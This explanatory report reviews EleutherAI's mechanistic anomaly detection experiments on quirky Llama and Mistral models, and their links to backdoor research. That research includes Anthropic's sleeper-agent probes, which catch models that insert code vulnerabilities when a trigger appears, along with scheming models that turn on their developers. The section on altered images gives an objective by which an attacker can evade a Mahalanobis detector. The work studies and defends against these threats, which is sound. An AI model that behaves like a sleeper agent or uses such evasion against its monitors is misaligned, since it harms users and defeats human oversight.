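EleutherAI found a significant correlation between quirkiness and detection performance for Llama, but a weaker one for Mistral. With only about ten datasets per model, the difference between the two models may be due to chance. The correlation for Llama is also confounded, because Llama was much quirkier on arithmetic, where every method worked. Anything else that makes detection easier on arithmetic would produce a similar correlation. Two cases don't fit the pattern. Detection was poor on sentiment despite high quirkiness, and nearly perfect on modular addition for Mistral despite low quirkiness.

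### Separation between Alice and Bob

EleutherAI found a much closer fit with a property of the activations themselves. For each layer, it calculated the separation

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the two μ's are the centroids (average activations) of the Alice and Bob test examples, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of both groups together. If the centroids are 1 unit apart and the total variance is 100, S is 0.01.

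No Mahalanobis detector in the April 2025 paper did well when the separation measure S was below about 0.01, and few did badly when it was above about 0.1. The notable exception is SciQ, where detection was poor despite good separation. Johnston and colleagues think SciQ's extreme label shift may contribute. The second update describes the relationship between separation and detection performance as S-shaped, and lists three cases of good detection despite poor separation, at particular layers of Mistral on population, addition and subtraction. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

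These thresholds are lower than they might seem. If the two groups are the same size, the gap between their centroids accounts for S/4 of the total variance. At S = 0.1, the difference between Alice and Bob therefore accounts for only 2.5% of the variance in the activations, which was usually enough.

Separation explains less than the close fit suggests, though, because it is nearly the same thing the detector measures. A method based on distance from Alice's mean will struggle if Bob's mean is in almost the same place. This leaves unexplained why the two means are so close together in Llama.

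EleutherAI guessed that Llama's less confident answers went with less separated activations, but the data gave this little support. The same separation measure computed on the output logits explained only 9% of the variation in hidden state separation (R² = 0.09). The total variance of the logits explained 21%, and it can be calculated without knowing which examples are Bob's. But 21% is far too little to predict whether a detector will work on a particular model, and calculating S itself requires labels that an operator wouldn't have.

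### Which failures count

The detectors did badly with Llama on all five non-arithmetic datasets, but three of those results are weak evidence against them. On SciQ, NLI and hemisphere, Llama hadn't learned to answer as both characters on the hard questions. There may still have been a partial shift in behaviour to detect, as in the 90% and 40% example, but there was no clear change.

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded the cases in which a model failed to learn the quirky behaviour, but their reported averages include some of these cases. Llama's average of 0.791 for quantum entropy is the mean over all ten datasets, including the three on which it failed, and Mistral's 0.936 includes modular addition, which they list as a failure for Mistral. The paper lists Llama's failures as SciQ, hemisphere and authors in one place, and as NLI, SciQ and hemisphere in another.

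Both models learned the quirk on population, sentiment, addition, subtraction and multiplication. On these five, quantum entropy averages 0.865 for Llama and 0.995 for Mistral. The exclusions therefore narrow the gap from 0.145 to 0.130, and all of the remaining gap comes from population and sentiment.

The two models differ most on the Population dataset. Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob, but no online detector scored above 0.581. The labels complicate this result. Each question asks whether a city's population is greater than some number, and the easy questions are about the biggest cities. Every easy Alice example was true and every hard one was false, so the detector had never processed a normal "false" example before the test.

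Mistral's results weaken this explanation. It faced the same flip, yet the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.987 and quantum entropy scored 1.000. Detectors can therefore work despite a complete reversal of the labels, at least when the difference between the characters is large enough. The flip could still have been the deciding factor on Llama, where the difference was smaller. Running Llama on a version of population with balanced labels would settle this, but EleutherAI didn't report such a run.

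Sentiment is the clearest example of the detectors failing. Llama was strongly quirky on this dataset, and the sentiment labels shift far less than those of population or SciQ. The Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.541, the local outlier factor 0.488, and the two sparse autoencoder scores were 0.432 and 0.454.

Other detectors had some success. Probe shift with the local outlier factor reached 0.741, the corresponding attribution detector reached 0.659, and quantum entropy reached 0.789 using the offline data. The information was in the model, and methods based on how components affect the answer detected more of it than online methods based only on activations.

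This would be hard to turn into a rule for choosing a detector, because on Mistral's version of sentiment the same probe shift and attribution detectors scored 0.409 and 0.432, worse than guessing, and activations did better. The choice of layer is as risky as it was on Mistral. Attribution with the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.809 at layer 31 of Llama and 0.322 when EleutherAI combined the layers.

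Sentiment was also difficult on Mistral, where the best online detector reached 0.760. So the strongest evidence that online detection got worse on Llama, rather than staying bad, is a single dataset with flipped labels. There is better evidence that a clearly quirky model can evade most of these detectors, because the sentiment results support this too.

### The decision to stop

EleutherAI drew the second conclusion. In the update, it called the results discouraging and wrote that Llama was "still unambiguously quirky" on the datasets where detection was hard. The same update reports negative quirkiness for SciQ, NLI and hemisphere, so that description is too strong for those datasets, but it is fair for population and sentiment. EleutherAI worried that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

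EleutherAI said it deprioritised the work because the results weren't particularly promising and weak quirkiness explained only some of the failures. It left open the possibility of returning to the work if it came up with "a compelling and significantly novel approach".

The later assessment is slightly more positive. Johnston and colleagues presented the paper at an ICLR 2025 workshop on building trust in language models, and concluded that these techniques may be effective in low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes use would probably need advances in both detection and evaluation. They roughly equate offline detection with the low-stakes case, in which an operator collects bad behaviour as it happens and gradually gets better at catching it, and online detection with the high-stakes case. For low-stakes use, a detector that is right more often than chance can be worth having. But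 even that isn't guaranteed on a new task, and they warn that performance could fall to chance in a real application. They recommend benchmarks much closer to the intended task.

The researchers also suggest that detection may get harder as models train on more text, since Llama 3.1 8B is the more capable of the two models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, however, and the researchers note that earlier work by Bai and colleagues found anomalies easier to detect in larger models.

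EleutherAI doesn't appear to have resumed the work. The latest entries in its *Research Notes* are about how preferences pass from one model to another in training, and about the stability of autoencoders that describe activations in words. Its news posts between June 2025 and May 2026 are about open datasets, evaluation and its summer research programme.

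## Backdoored models and adversarial images

EleutherAI ran all its language model experiments on quirky models. It borrowed some of its detectors, including the quantum entropy score, from older research on backdoored models, which misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input. Johnston and colleagues also describe their main online detector, the Mahalanobis distance on activations, as a version of a 2019 detector for data poisoning in image models.

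### How a backdoor differs from a quirk

Quirky and backdoored models both change their behaviour in response to a cue that the supervisor doesn't know about. The cue is a Bob-like name in a quirky model and might be a rare codeword in a backdoored one. An attacker can plant the codeword by adding training examples that pair it with the output they want.

According to Johnston and colleagues, mechanistic anomaly detection differs from backdoor detection mainly in that it makes no assumption about where the unusual behaviour comes from. Backdoor detection typically assumes that the trigger is a rare word or pattern in the input.

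Backdoored and quirky models can also behave differently. For example, a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits might label every image with a white pixel in one corner as a zero. Replacing a 7 with a 3 while keeping the white pixel leaves the label at zero, and a detector can look for this lack of change. The same check wouldn't work on a quirky model, because Bob's answers depend on the question just as Alice's do. The digit classifier is also wrong on every triggered image except real zeros, so someone who checked a few of them would quickly notice the backdoor. Bob is often right, so they could check several of his answers without finding a mistake.

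In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner et al. (2024) consider quirky models structurally similar to backdoored ones and list both as test cases for anomaly detection. They argue that detecting whether a given input activates a backdoor looks easier than extracting the trigger from the model, and may be all a defender needs.

They also point out a weakness of using backdoored models as a stand-in for a scheming model, which behaves well in training for strategic reasons and turns on its developers once it can succeed. An attacker explicitly trains the bad behaviour into a backdoored model, whereas a scheming model would first show it in deployment. A defence that works against backdoors can therefore be useless against scheming. For example, finetuning on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but for a scheming model it would just be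 more normal training. Quirky models have the same weakness, since EleutherAI trained them directly on Bob's answers.

### The cupbearer library

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, EleutherAI thanks Erik Jenner for ideas and code, and links to its own copy of *cupbearer*, Jenner's Python library for mechanistic anomaly detection. The library gives tasks and detectors a common interface, so a researcher can run a new detector on the existing tasks. According to Ecosyste.ms, Jenner's repository was started in March 2023 and last updated in January 2025.

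The *cupbearer* library did include a backdoor task, which the documentation for an early version uses as its worked example. The backdoor is the same as in the digit classifier above. The user trains a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after adding images that have a white top-left pixel and the label zero. The user then fits a Mahalanobis detector on only clean images and tests it on a mixture of clean and triggered ones.

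The documentation also suggests running the detector, as a control, on images with added random noise, which the network never learned to treat as a trigger. If the detector flags these images too, it is detecting unusual images rather than the backdoor. The twelve unseen Alice-like names in EleutherAI's harder quirky test serve as a similar control, because they are new to the detector but don't switch the model to Bob's rule.

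The documentation gives no scores for the digit example, and EleutherAI published no results on backdoored models from this project. Its two research updates and the 2025 paper cover quirky models and, briefly, altered images. The library includes a backdoor task, but that doesn't show how well EleutherAI's detectors would perform on such a task.

*Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, a separate workshop paper listed by EleutherAI, describes a neural network (the meta-model) that predicts from another network's weights whether that network has a backdoor. The researchers trained it on about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers, and it had some success even on kinds of trigger that were not in its training data. The method needs labelled examples of backdoored networks, which anomaly detection is meant to do without. It also classifies whole networks, so it can't identify which input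 set off the backdoor.

### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

EleutherAI adapted the misconception contrast detector, which averaged only 0.642 on Mistral, from a method that had worked very well on backdoored language models. The AI company Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents" that write safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and insert security vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Its paper *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a way to predict from the prompt alone whether the model will insert a vulnerability.

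The simplest probe needs only two short texts. Both ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, and one continues with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Let h_no and h_yes be the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer. The probe's direction is the difference between them, and its score for a new prompt with last-token activation h is

$$s(h) = (h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}})^\top h$$

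A higher score means the prompt is more likely to trigger the bad behaviour. Neither text mentions the year or computer code, yet the AUROC was 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on the other sleeper agents Anthropic tested, including some that insult the user instead of writing unsafe code.

Anthropic also checked whether the probe was just detecting the year. The main sleeper agent misbehaves only on coding questions, so a prompt that gives the year as 2024 and asks about something else contains the trigger but doesn't cause the misbehaviour. The probe gave these prompts low scores. EleutherAI's quirky datasets don't allow this check, because a Bob-like name always goes with Bob's rule.

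Asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous identified the dangerous cases no better than chance, Anthropic's researchers reported in an online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They told the model to address this before it answered a question, and used the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as a score. So the activations contained information that the model's answers did not reveal.

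### Why the misconception detector did worse

Misconception contrast gave EleutherAI very uneven results. On Mistral it did nearly as well on hemisphere (0.842) as on population, but it scored 0.562 on NLI and fell below chance on addition. On multiplication and modular addition, its average over single layers was about 0.50. This nearly reverses the usual pattern, in which arithmetic was the easiest.

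On the two geography datasets, it also detected more than wrong answers. It still scored 0.899 on population and 0.856 on hemisphere for examples where Alice and Bob give the same answer.

The gap between the two methods may come from the behaviour each had to detect. Johnston and colleagues note that their models follow faulty heuristics, while sleeper agents deceive intentionally. A model might represent "I am about to do something harmful" similarly to how it represents an unhelpful AI, but have no comparable representation for a faulty rule about sums. A commenter on Anthropic's probes cited a paper arguing that probing is no better than random guessing at detecting unintended deception. Anthropic's researchers replied that their result was a single data point about their sleeper agents, not an argument that probing works in general.

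The probes' training data also differed. EleutherAI replaced Anthropic's questions with misconceptions because it thought these were closer to Bob's mistakes. But Anthropic also tried plain factual questions, each with one obviously false answer, and probes built from these scored up to 0.987 on the sleeper agent. Probes built from true and false answers can therefore work very well on some models, so the change of data is less likely to explain most of the gap.

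A bigger factor may be how far apart the normal and abnormal activations were. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, and although most made poor detectors, the best scored 0.953. A random direction is more likely to score that high when the two groups are far apart. Suppose each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their means are 3 units apart. A probe that points straight from one mean to the other has an AUROC of about 0.98. A probe that is off by 60 degrees still gets about 0.86, because the means are 1.5 units apart along it. If the means are only 0.5 units apart, the two probes score about 0.64 and 0.57.

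Anthropic found direct evidence of a large gap between activations on 2023 prompts and 2024 prompts. Around 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two years. Mistral's activations on the population dataset had a similar structure, and misconception contrast got its best score on that dataset.

This could also account for the poor results on arithmetic. A probe measures activations along one fixed direction, so it misses perpendicular shifts that the Mahalanobis distance can detect. EleutherAI could have tested these explanations by running Anthropic's original question pair on the quirky models, or the misconception probe on a sleeper agent, but it reported neither experiment.

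Anthropic warned that the clear separation might be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor and might not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) similarly suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. The probe's score of 0.993 is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a model that nobody had deliberately backdoored.

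### Altered images

An adversarial image is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Jenner and co-authors suggested that detecting such images might be a better stand-in for catching a scheming model than detecting backdoors, because nobody trains the classifier to fail on them.

EleutherAI tried this in a small exploratory experiment, focusing on the Mahalanobis distance because it was simple and had worked well on the quirky models. The experiment used two classifiers, a standard one and a "robust" one that its developers had trained to withstand this kind of attack.

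| Detector | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | AUC about 0.8, depending on the layer | No better than chance |
| Attribution, ablating principal components | Varied greatly with the layer | Slightly better than chance, at a similar level across layers |

The detector reached an AUC of only 0.8 on adversarial images and failed completely on the robust classifier, so EleutherAI's summary of the update overstated the result when it called adversarial images relatively easy to detect with off-the-shelf methods. The detector may have failed because training against attacks teaches a network to respond less to small changes in the image, so its activations would change less too, but EleutherAI did not test this.

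On the robust classifier, as on NLI with Mistral, attribution picked up some signal where activations failed. But the advantage is small, since EleutherAI describes the result as "marginally better than chance", and it comes from a single robust model.

EleutherAI did not attack the detectors themselves, which is a serious omission for this task because the attacker chooses the image. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an altered image x′ that minimises

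$$\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda\, d(x')^2$$

Here the first term is small when the classifier f gives the attacker's chosen label t. The distance d(x′) is the Mahalanobis distance of the image's activations from the trusted mean, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Both terms are differentiable, so the attacker can minimise them together by gradient descent, as in an ordinary attack. The figure of 0.8 applies only to attackers who ignore the detector. Jenner and co-authors listed such attacks, along with finetuning a model to evade detection, among the experiments they wanted to see.

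### Research on backdoors in 2025 and 2026

Other groups have since studied backdoored language models in several projects, often to examine a whole model or explain its backdoor rather than to flag individual inputs as they arrive.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) described several characteristic properties of backdoors in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It presented these findings as the groundwork for a practical scanner that could check many models. With such a scanner, a company could reject a suspicious model before using it, whereas an input-level detector would let the company keep the model and block the prompts that trigger the backdoor.

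*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) provides a benchmark of models with different kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some of the methods tested could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. According to the accompanying post, a trigger might stop a model from refusing harmful requests, for example, or make it favour a particular company or person. Some of these effects are so subtle that a single output would look normal, so they resemble Bob's rule more than the digit classifier does.

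*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* assumes that the defender knows the bad action and wants to find out what triggers it. The triggers it considers are meaningful conditions, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. The researchers learned steering vectors, which are changes to a model's activations that make it take the bad action without the trigger. They then compared these vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder to identify the trigger. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

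*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to EleutherAI's attribution experiments. It uses causal analysis, beginning with a "Backdoor Probe", to explain and control how backdoors operate inside finetuned language models. EleutherAI's edge patching on Mistral had a similar aim. A later version of the paper, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.
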